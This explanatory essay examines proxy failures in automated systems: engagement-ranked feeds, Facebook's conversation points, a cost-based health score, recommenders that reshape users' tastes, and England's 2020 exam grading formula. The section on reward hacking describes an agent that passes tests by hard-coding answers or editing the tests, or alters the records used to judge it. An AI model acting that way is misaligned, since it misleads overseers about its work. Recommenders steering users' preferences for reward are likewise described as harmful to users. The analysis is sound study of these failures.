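The European Commission has complained that TikTok puts viewing time ahead of users' own requests. Viewing time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. TikTok can measure how long a person watches a video, but not whether she was glad she watched it. People who build AI agents have the same difficulty, because they must also reward a system for something they can measure. An agent is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its designers or users intend, and a poor proxy is a common cause.

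A feed and an agent can therefore go wrong for the same reason, but they may differ in what each can do to raise its score. That difference matters for the mechanism version of the claim, that agency adds causes of harm that simpler systems lack.

### How the worst post comes first

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

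In a toy model of a feed, each post has a value, which is how much the user benefits from seeing it, and a pull, which is anything else that makes her click or comment, such as outrage or a teasing headline. The ranker predicts her engagement perfectly, but engagement is the sum of value and pull.

| Post | Value | Pull | Predicted engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from a friend | 5 | 0 | 5 |
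| Useful article with a catchy headline | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Insult she can't resist answering | −2 | 9 | 7 |

The ranker puts the insult first, although it is the only post that leaves her worse off.

A larger pool of posts makes this worse. If one post in 100 is like the insult and the rest are like the friend's news, a larger pool is more likely to contain an insult, and the ranker shows an insult first whenever there is one.

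| Posts in the pool | Chance of at least one insult | Average value of the top post |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 per cent | 4.3 |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 0.6 |
| 500 | 99 per cent | −2.0 |

A post picked at random would have an average value of 4.9 in every row.

This happens because the posts with the most pull are also the least valuable. If value and pull are unrelated, a larger pool still improves the top post, though by less than it could. For example, if both follow bell curves and pull varies twice as much as value, the top post out of 1,000 is on average 1.4 standard deviations more valuable than a typical post, while the most valuable of the 1,000 is 3.2 above. If value and pull instead have a correlation of −0.8, the top post is on average 1.4 standard deviations less valuable than a typical one, and a larger pool lowers its value further.

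Both situations probably occur in real feeds. Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, who slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the political ones.

### Longer sessions, smaller benefits

A company could easily fix the toy feed if it could see value and pull separately. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can't see them separately. It compares the company to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may think she loves them and refill the bowl, although she was hoping he would take it away.

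In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and what she really wants is what the thoughtful side wants. She sees one post at a time. If a post appeals to her impulsive side, she moves on to the next one automatically, and otherwise she thinks about whether to leave. The chance that a post appeals to impulse, *p*, is its "moreishness". After each post there is also a chance *q* that she still wants more. Until she has had enough, each post is worth *v* to her on average, and *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead. On average, then:

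posts seen = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wants and the second covers those she sees afterwards because she can't stop. If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she stays away. The table uses invented values of 2 for *v*, 1 for *W* and 0.9 for *q*, so she wants 10 posts on average and gains 1 from each.

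| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A company that made its posts steadily more moreish would see a user's sessions lengthen until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the level that maximises use leaves her with no net benefit. If the company had instead improved its posts so that she wanted 19 of them, her session would have been the same length, 19 posts, but her net benefit would have been 19 instead of 1.

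Moreishness isn't always bad. If more tempting posts are also better, use and benefit rise together up to a point, after which more use no longer means more benefit. The model describes a simplified user who knows her own habits well enough to predict whether a visit is worth it, and it can't show how many real users resemble her. It does show that the problem can arise without a greedy company or software that plans.

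### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook tried to replace one proxy with a better one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that interacting with others was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends and rank them higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over public content, and keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting.

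The Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents about the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook measured success in points. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Before multipliers, a family photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, and a post that drew ten long comments in an argument would earn 300.

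Some of this worked as intended. People spent less time on Facebook, comments declined more slowly, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. One political party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

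Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and nobody could observe what would have happened in these countries if the ranking had stayed the same. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are better evidence of what people posted than of what readers came to believe. The experiments with feeds mostly found little or no effect on readers' beliefs.

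In the toy feed the pool of posts is fixed. People posting on Facebook could see which posts did well and write more like them, so the ranking changed which posts were in the pool as well as their order. If insults rise from one post in 100 to one in 20, even a pool of 50 posts is 92 per cent likely to contain an insult.

Facebook's data scientists suggested that its ranking system stop giving a bonus to posts likely to be shared or commented on further down a long chain of reshares. In early tests on civic and health information, removing the bonus reduced the spread of false content, and the company made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other topics if it meant a material loss of the interactions that Facebook scored with points. Facebook had introduced the points as a sign of users' wellbeing, but a possible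 loss of points became a reason to reject a change that might have helped users.

### A health score that measured cost

A proxy can fail even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software used insurance records, excluding race, to predict each patient's care costs for the coming year. Sick people usually need more care, so cost seemed a sensible stand-in for illness.

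The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of its score and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The score predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include poverty, lower trust in doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

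Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

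Changing what the software predicted helped much more. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. A score combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced that difference by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

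Cost already understated Black patients' illness before anyone used it as a target, so this isn't strictly a case of Goodhart's law. The score did not learn from its own effects, and no patient changed her behaviour to improve her position. The harm was still diffuse. A patient who missed out on a nurse had no reason to suspect the score, and the researchers found the fault only because they had the score's inputs, its results and patients' medical records.

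### What reward hacking adds

The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race was an example of reward hacking. Similarly, a programming agent rewarded for passing a set of tests might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. If it has permission to edit the tests, it might change them instead.

Krueger and colleagues describe the shared problem as one of ends and means. Designers specify the result they want, but they also care how the system achieves it, and it is hard to write a score that rules out every unacceptable method. The health score, the Facebook ranking and the boat all did well on the measure they were given but fell short of what people wanted.

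A feed and a misaligned agent differ in who finds the method. A one-shot ranker chooses among posts that people wrote, so it can promote an insult but can't write one. The boat discovered for itself that circling was rewarded, and an agent with tools can combine steps into a strategy that no person suggested. On Facebook, publishers and political parties found the method by trying different posts, seeing which ones the ranking rewarded and making more of them. The feed and the people posting to it together behaved rather like the boat, but the parties knew what they were doing and told Facebook's researchers about it. Someone investigating a trained agent might have to work out its strategy from its actions.

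Agents can also have more ways to cheat. The health score had no access to the hospital's accounts, whereas an agent with broad permissions may be able to change the records people use to judge it. Simple software can also have a gap between measure and goal, so that gap can't be the basis for the mechanism version of the claim. A better argument for it is that agency lets a system find and use methods that no person gave it.

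### Systems that gain by changing their users

A ranker that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them easier to predict. For example, it could drive away people with unusual tastes, or encourage the rest to like one kind of article. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system can have this incentive without acting on it. Training on immediate results alone does not reward a ranker for the later benefit of changing someone, so it does not reveal the incentive.

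They tested this with a simulated news service. Users became more interested in the topic of whichever article the recommender put at the top, and used the service less if that article did not interest them. Some recommenders learned only from their immediate accuracy, while others also went through the outer loop described earlier, in which the best performers regularly replaced the worst. The outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner, but their users' interests also changed faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, users' interests changed more with the outer loop only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, which suggests that only strong performers could exploit the incentive.

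A possible remedy is to rotate recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender benefits from the changes it causes. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma experiment but not in the simulated news service. The researchers built the drift in users' interests into that simulation, so it can show that a training method makes drift worse, but not that real readers drift this way.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, studies recommenders trained directly for long-term engagement. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the recommenders could get more engagement from them. The researchers measured engagement, then rated the same chosen items twice, once against the tastes users had at the start and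 once against the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They trained some recommenders with a penalty for shifting users' tastes, which they applied by adding these two ratings to the engagement score.

| Recommender | Engagement | Rated by initial tastes | Rated by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
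| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would not have liked with their original tastes. The recommender that considered only the next choice also changed users' tastes, though less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender stayed closest to users' original tastes but had the lowest engagement in the table, a loss that a company would have to accept. The same ability to plan let the recommender both steer users and avoid steering them.

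Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a feed would be rewarded for changing its users, and they say that not every real setting is like that. They also accept that a feed shouldn't keep people's tastes fixed. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommendation, for example, may be glad that their tastes changed.

There is little evidence about whether changing users helps real recommenders meet their objectives. Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning and reported better performance. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The experiment on X doesn't settle the question, because a feed can change people's opinions even if the change doesn't help it meet its objective.

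A stronger test would run a next-click ranker and a long-horizon ranker on the same platform and check whether the second moved people towards tastes that increased its reward. Even without long-horizon software, a company can create the same pressure by keeping whichever ranker leads people to use the platform most. Facebook could have made that choice using the number of people on the site each day. According to Hagey and Horwitz, its tests in August 2018 found that the new ranking mostly improved that number.

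### Ranking by other signals

The obvious response is to rank posts by something closer to what users value. In 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. The company's head of ranking said that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the most substantial independent test, found that alternative feeds could reduce polarisation without losing engagement. The preregistered study followed 9,386 people across several platforms for six months. Some of the rankings came from a competition in which expert judges chose entries that were practical and theoretically sound.

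Another approach lets users choose the signal. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes how Kolluri and colleagues used language models to let people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this gives a user's thoughtful side some control before the impulsive side starts scrolling. It will help only people who use it, and most participants in the X experiment had been using the default feed.

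Any new signal is also a proxy that authors can learn to exploit, as they did when Facebook awarded points for conversation instead of counting time. None of the experiments with alternative feeds could test how authors would adapt, because they covered too few users for a publisher or political party to notice. If a large platform ranked posts by a language model's ratings of how respectful they were, authors would have a reason to learn what gets a high rating, and might express the same hostility in polite words.

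A company can partly protect itself by keeping a second measure that doesn't affect the ranking and that nobody has a reason to game. Facebook had one in the summer of 2018, when its data scientists repeatedly surveyed users. Many said the quality of their feeds had declined, at about the time the company's tests showed more people using the site every day.

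## Why was the UK's 2020 exam grading algorithm caught within days?

When a formula set A-level grades in England in August 2020, pupils could compare their results with the grades their teachers had predicted. Pupils usually take these exams at 18, and universities use the grades to choose students. The predictions gave pupils a second measure, much as user surveys gave Facebook's staff something to compare with the ranking's own score. Like the Robodebt rule, the formula did no planning, but the government abandoned it four days after the results came out.

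### How the formula worked

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to produce grades that followed a similar pattern to other years. Schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and ranked pupils against their classmates. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades, so the method relied mainly on the rankings.

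For all but small groups, the exam boards then did the following for each subject in each school:

1. They worked out what share of the school's recent pupils had reached each grade.
2. They used national records to estimate what share would be expected to reach it, given the pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. They did this once for the school's past pupils and once for the 2020 group.
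3. They added the difference between the two estimates to the school's past share.
4. They handed out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
5. They adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep each subject's results close to a prediction for the whole country.

The first three steps come down to one line:

share for 2020 = c + r × (q − p)

Here *c* is the school's past share, *p* is the estimate for past pupils and *q* is the estimate for the 2020 group. The factor *r* shrinks the adjustment if some pupils' GCSE results are missing. In Ofqual's example, 6.7 per cent of a school's past pupils had got an A* (the top grade), *p* was 5.2, *q* was 6.5 and *r* was 0.89. The share for 2020 was therefore 7.9 per cent, so the best three of 35 pupils got the top grade.

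This calculation does not use teachers' predicted grades. Those grades counted only in small groups, where past results are a poor guide. Ofqual measured group size by averaging this year's entry with the total entry over recent years, weighted towards the smaller number. If the average was above 15, only the formula counted. At the lowest averages only the teachers' grades counted, and in between the exam boards combined the two. A school with 25 pupils this year and 75 over the previous three years had an average of 37.5, so its teachers' grades had no influence.

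### The best pupil in a class of 25

Suppose none of those 75 earlier pupils got the top grade, and this year's class had similar GCSE results to theirs. The school's share of top grades is then zero. Under Ofqual's rule, the best pupil in a class of 25 gets the top grade only if that share is at least 2 per cent, which is half a pupil. So she gets an A at best, even if her teacher is certain she deserves more.

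Her own GCSE results would not have been enough to get her the top grade. In the national records that Ofqual used as an illustration, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE went on to get the top grade, compared with 0.5 per cent of those near the middle. Replacing one middling pupil with one from the top tenth therefore raises the class's expected share of top grades by about 1.4 points. That is still below the 2 needed for one top grade, so the school would need two such pupils. The national adjustment of grade boundaries at the end could still lift a pupil who was just short of a grade.

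Ofqual knew about the problem of strong pupils in weak schools. At a September hearing, recorded in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), an MP put the share of young people affected at about 0.2 per cent. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, replied that finding these pupils required human judgement. He said Ofqual had been planning for the exam boards to tell pupils who were likely cases on results day that they had good grounds for appeal.

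### Whose grades fell

Schools submitted 718,276 A-level grades. The formula lowered 39.1 per cent of them, or about 281,000: 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. It raised just over 2 per cent.

The teachers had been generous. Almost all of those Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. The teachers' predictions would have raised the share of grades at A or above from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 37.7 per cent, while the formula raised it to 27.6 per cent.

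The benefit varied by type of school.

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 formula | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9 per cent | 48.6 per cent | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 per cent | 21.8 per cent | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside council control) | 23.6 per cent | 25.3 per cent | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 per cent | 37.2 per cent | +1.2 |
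| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5 per cent | 20.8 per cent | +0.3 |

Small classes explain much of this, because they kept their teachers' generous grades. Nearly three-quarters of the schools entering pupils for Latin had small groups, and the share of Latin results at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In psychology, where only 8 per cent of schools had small groups, the gap was half a percentage point.

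Critics focused on the 4.7-point gain at fee-paying schools. Relative to where each started, comprehensives gained about 10 per cent and fee-paying schools about 11. The colleges, with their large classes, have the stronger complaint. Taylor told the MPs that fee-paying schools would have had a bigger advantage without the formula.

The Department for Education also confirmed on 14 August that at grade C and above, the formula had cut the results of poorer pupils by 10.4 points and those of better-off pupils by 8.3. The formula may have been harsher on poorer pupils, or their teachers may have been more generous to begin with. A later Ofqual study of that summer's grades concluded that poorer students had been treated fairly, according to Education Business' *Students from poorer families not disadvantaged by summer 2020 grades* (2021).

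A lowered grade could still be correct. Taylor asked the MPs to imagine 1,000 pupils who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B. The formula also gave about 200 of them a B, but chose them using statistics and teachers' rankings. If it had chosen no better than chance, 160 of those 200 would have got an A in a real exam, and 160 of the 800 who received an A would have missed it. Good rankings make both groups of 160 smaller but keep them equal in size. Only the pupils who lost out have a reason to complain.

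Ofqual emphasised that in tests on 2019 data the method was right to within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-levels. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported the committee's later complaint that Ofqual had not told it about a predictive accuracy figure of 60 per cent, which must refer to getting the grade exactly right.

### The warnings before results day

Outsiders had spotted the main weakness by early summer. Researchers at University College London told the Education Committee that using schools' past results could penalise high achievers in schools with a poor record, according to *Halfon right*, a post from the higher education think tank HEPI. In its July report, the committee asked Ofqual to be completely open about its model. It also said that pupils without support would find it almost impossible to prove bias on appeal, Tes reported. The committee's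 chair, Robert Halfon, wrote in *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* the day before results that the system "could result in a huge social injustice".

One of the most persistent critics was a parent, Huy Duong, whom the Guardian called "the father who foresaw A-level algorithm flaws". Duong wrote in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that a school's past performance in a subject is only weakly associated with the ability of that year's pupils, and that the rankings also contained errors.

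The Royal Statistical Society had been raising concerns since Ofqual's first consultation, and repeated them a week before results day in *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020). It had also offered two of its fellows as independent advisers, but Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. The society's president and a vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon, told the statistics regulator that this gave the society "real concern". Ofqual (2020) replied that it had given the society assurances about the agreement on 3 July, and that the complaint had caused widespread misunderstanding.

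A member of the House of Lords later said that Cambridge Assessment, which owned one of the exam boards, had warned Ofqual and the department of serious flaws two weeks before the results (Parallel Parliament's *Education*, 2020).

Scotland had a similar dispute first. All four UK nations had combined teachers' judgements with earlier results in similar ways, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. Scottish pupils got their results on 4 August, and on 11 August, after protests, the Scottish government restored the grades that its exam authority had lowered. Taylor told MPs that the Scottish protests were about harm to disadvantaged communities, and that Ofqual was confident its own method did not have that fault. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept the formula but promised that pupils could appeal using their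 mock exam results.

### From results to withdrawal

English pupils received their grades on Thursday 13 August. On Saturday afternoon Ofqual published rules for the mock exam appeals, which it said it had agreed with Williamson's office. According to Taylor, Williamson phoned that evening to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about 10 p.m. and took the rules down. By then, parents had begun legal action, according to PoliticsHome's *A-level chaos after exam regulator withdraws appeal guidance*.

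The board expected the mock exam route to give 85 to 90 per cent of candidates their teachers' grade anyway. It would also take too long for pupils with university offers and exclude those without a usable mock result. Ofqual decided on Sunday evening to return to the teachers' grades, and the government announced the decision on Monday 17 August. Each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's (Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020)). GCSE results were due three days later, so no GCSE pupil received a grade that the formula had lowered.

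### Why the formula lasted only four days

By July, Ofqual was clearly in charge of the formula, outsiders understood it well enough to predict its failures, and ministers could have changed course without much difficulty. They did so only after results day, so those conditions may have helped but were not enough on their own.

On results day, each pupil received her own grade and had something to compare it with. University applicants had usually seen a predicted grade, and schools had a record of the grades they had submitted. Errors were harder to notice when these grades matched. Halfon's committee had heard concerns that teachers tend to underestimate high-attaining pupils from poor families. If the formula agreed with a teacher's low estimate, nothing looked wrong to such a pupil, even though she got her results on the same day and from the same regulator as everyone else. The return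 to teachers' grades did not help her either.

The results came out together, so a head teacher could compare a whole year group's grades in a morning and see a pattern, whereas Robodebt recipients opened their letters alone over several years. The pupils also had allies who were used to dealing with officials. Research Professional News reported "fury among students and school leaders" on results day, and every MP had affected families in their constituency.

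Openness was of limited help, because Ofqual published the full method only on results day. In a letter to Halfon of 6 August, Ofqual (2020) refused to publish it sooner, partly because pupils might try to work out their grades and get them wrong. Early critics had relied on the consultations and the outline Ofqual had made public. But Ofqual published the 39.1 per cent figure on the morning of results day, so no one had to sue or wait for an inquiry to learn the size of the problem.

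The system was easy to identify because there was a single regulator, but it was harder than expected to agree on who was to blame. Taylor accepted that Ofqual alone had designed the formula, but pointed out that ministers had cancelled the exams against its first advice and told it to keep results in line with earlier years. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Within ten days of the withdrawal, Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and Johnson removed the department's most senior official, while Williamson kept his job.

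Reversing the decision was also unusually easy. The exam boards already held a complete set of replacement grades, which schools had submitted in June. Because every pupil kept the higher of the two grades, nobody's results got worse, and anyone who lost out in some other way would have had trouble noticing.

One case can't show how much each of these conditions contributed. Scotland reversed its decision almost as fast, but it had nearly all the same conditions, so comparing the two cases doesn't help separate the effects of each condition.

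### The harm that remained

The most widespread harm was grade inflation, which came from the remedy. Since no pupil could end up below her teacher's grade, at least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were now at A or above, up from 25.2 per cent the year before. Grades from 2019 and 2020 were no longer comparable. This harm is diffuse in the strict sense, because someone who had earned a B in 2019 might lose a job to someone with a generous A from 2020 and never know why.

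The remedy also brought back the unfairness that Ofqual had designed the formula to remove. If one school predicted how its pupils would do on a good day and another how they would do on an ordinary day, equally able pupils got different grades. Pupils of the more cautious teachers lost out, but they could not have shown it without seeing how other schools had graded. Some candidates had no school that could predict their grades, and they received none that summer.

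Lost university places are hard to count, partly because a pupil who settled for another course before the grades changed appears in the admissions figures as a success. Between 13 and 17 August, universities turned away applicants who had missed their offers and gave some of the places to others. Once teachers' grades replaced the algorithm's, many applicants had met their offers, but popular courses were full. Ministers lifted their limits on student numbers, and some applicants accepted a place for the following year, which left fewer places for that year's applicants.

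When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, it used teachers' grades without a formula to adjust them, which HEPI's *The school grading drama unfolds in five acts* described as lurching "to the opposite extreme". A-level results rose further, and Ofqual did not bring them back to roughly the 2019 standard until 2023. Whittaker's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* reports a warning from the Office for Statistics Regulation that public bodies might now be "less willing" to use statistical models.

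## Do scale, opacity and institutional embedding explain the pattern?

The exam formula and Robodebt were both fixed rules that a public body applied to hundreds of thousands of people, but the exam formula lasted four days and Robodebt more than four years. Neither had much agency, so something else must explain the difference. Long before AI agents became a common concern, critics of automated decisions offered explanations based on a system's scale, its opacity and its institutional embedding, meaning that organisations act on a system's output and resist correcting it.

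### Explanations that leave agency out

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm that involves a computer:

- Many hands: so many people and firms contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose action caused the harm.
- Bugs: developers present errors as a natural hazard of programming, and therefore as nobody's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the humans behind it.
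- Ownership without liability: software companies keep the rights to their products, while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for the results.

Boris Johnson's remark about a "mutant algorithm" is an example of scapegoating. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, updated her account in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They argue that the barriers come from how companies produce software and how institutions use it, and are not necessarily built into the software itself. Machine learning makes some of them worse. If developers expect a skin cancer detector to be right 94 per cent of the time, they can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the other 6 per cent. If its accuracy later falls, they can call that a bug. Developers also build on models that other companies have trained,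 so more people are involved in making each system. But Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harm through these layers "an addressable technical challenge", a more optimistic view than that of recent papers on agents.

American agencies traditionally had to give people a hearing before deciding their cases, and to consult the public before making general rules. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems escape both requirements. A programmer who mistranslates a law into code has in effect made a new rule that nobody debated, and a hearing about one person's case is unlikely to uncover it.

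Her main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that were not in the law. Caseworkers reviewed the computer's decisions, but hundreds of thousands were still wrong. Staff entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

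Citron also explained why hearings rarely expose such faults. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing what she stands to lose, and how much the extra procedure would improve accuracy, against its cost to the government. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to explain the code and each error costs a claimant $2,000 (both sums are invented). Each hearing considers only one claimant, whose case doesn't justify hiring the expert. But Colorado's system made up to 11,000 errors a month, which would cost claimants up to $22 million, so the expert would be worth hiring for all of them together.

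In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical skill, and the complexity of models that learn from large amounts of data, which even experts may be unable to interpret. Secrecy alone was enough to make Robodebt opaque. Horizon was opaque both because of secrecy and because few jurors could have read its code.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil identifies the most destructive models by their opacity, scale and damage, according to *The Devil You Don't Know*, Comment's review of her book. She contrasts them with the models that baseball teams use, whose predictions anyone can check against the next day's results. She also complains that victims must meet a higher standard of evidence than the models do. Washington's school district dismissed a teacher after a formula based on her pupils' test results gave her a low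 score. An official later accepted that the numbers for her class might have been wrong, but still thought the district had treated her fairly because the evidence was not conclusive.

*Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2025) comes closest to describing the kind of harm that other researchers attribute to agents. Lu argues that many algorithmic harms are small, hard to see and cumulative. One unauthorised collection of someone's data may reveal little about her, but a hundred may reveal a great deal. Lu names opacity and a lack of accountability, but not agency, as the factors that let these harms grow. Lu also calls opacity an inherent feature of AI systems, which may be true of some, but Robodebt's opacity was deliberate.

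### The cases side by side

The causes these accounts propose are plausible, but they don't explain why some faults last much longer than others. The table compares the main cases, from shortest delay to longest. A fault counts as officially accepted once a court, a regulator or the operator has publicly acknowledged it. The burden of proof listed is the one people faced in practice, which in Horizon's case differed from the legal burden.

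| System | Start | Fault officially accepted | Time between | Number affected | Could victims compare? | Burden of proof | Owner | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam formula | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days | About 281,000 lowered grades | Yes, with teachers' grades | Pupil, on appeal | Exam regulator | Low |
| Michigan's MiDAS | October 2013 | December 2016 | About 3 years | About 44,000 reversed fraud findings | Partly, with pay records | Claimant | State agency | Low |
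| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | Over 4 years | About 433,000 people | Partly, with old payslips | Recipient | Government department | Low |
| Dutch risk model | 2013 | 2020 | About 7 years | Roughly 42,000 recognised victims of the wider affair | No | Parent | Tax office | Low to medium |
| Horizon | 1999–2000 | December 2019 | 19 to 20 years | More than 14,000 people compensated | No, Fujitsu held the fault records | Sub-postmaster | Post Office, with software from Fujitsu | Low |
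| Credit scores (errors on thin files) | Decades ago | Not accepted | Still open | Unknown | No | Applicant | Credit bureaus and lenders | Low to medium |
| Feeds that rank by predicted clicks | 2000s | Disputed | Still open | Unknown | No | User or regulator | Platforms | Medium |

Some dates are debatable. Michigan turned off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 16 months before its review of them became public. The Dutch dates refer to the use of nationality in the risk model, and the repayment rule that ruined most of the families has a separate history.

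Horizon's fault lasted about 1,800 times as long as the exam formula's, although both systems had little agency, so agency can't account for that difference. The three systems with more agency (the Dutch model, credit scores and feeds) are all towards the slow end, which might support the graded version, but the fault in Horizon, which only kept accounts, lasted longer than in any other settled case.

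Scale doesn't explain the delays either. The exam formula affected a whole country on one morning, and reaching so many people at once probably helped to expose it. Horizon had far fewer known victims than Robodebt but lasted more than four times as long. The burden of proof doesn't explain the delays, because in practice it fell on the people affected in every case. It may partly explain why all these systems did harm, but not why some did so for much longer.

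The systems' owners differed in what they stood to gain. Robodebt promised savings, Michigan collected penalties, and the Post Office recovered money from its branches. The exam regulator earned nothing from a lowered grade. That may have made it easier for the regulator to give way, but differences in financial gain don't explain why Michigan's fault came out so much sooner than Horizon's.

### Who had something to compare the result with

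The order of the delays best fits how easily the people affected could check a system's output against something else. Pupils had their teachers' grades, welfare recipients might have had old pay records, and sub-postmasters had no independent record of what Horizon should have shown. Credit applicants and social media users have even less to check against, and their cases are still open.

Five settled cases are weak evidence. Suppose we sort them by how good a comparison was available, and one has a good comparison, two have a partial one and two have none. Those labels can be assigned in 30 ways, so a factor with no connection to delay would match the order of the delays perfectly one time in 30. With four unrelated factors to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is about 13 per cent. Whoever sorts the cases also already knows how long each one took, which makes a match easier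 to find.

Opacity fits the order nearly as well, because people who couldn't see how a system worked usually lacked a comparison too. Events within single cases help to separate the two explanations. The exam formula was equally open to every pupil, but those whose teachers had underestimated them had no useful comparison and noticed nothing wrong. Medical records exposed the bias in the American health score, and would have done so however complicated the model was. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County were also helped to resist faulty scores by case records rather than by understanding the software. Someone other than the victim can make the comparison, as Amsterdam did when it tested its own risk score.

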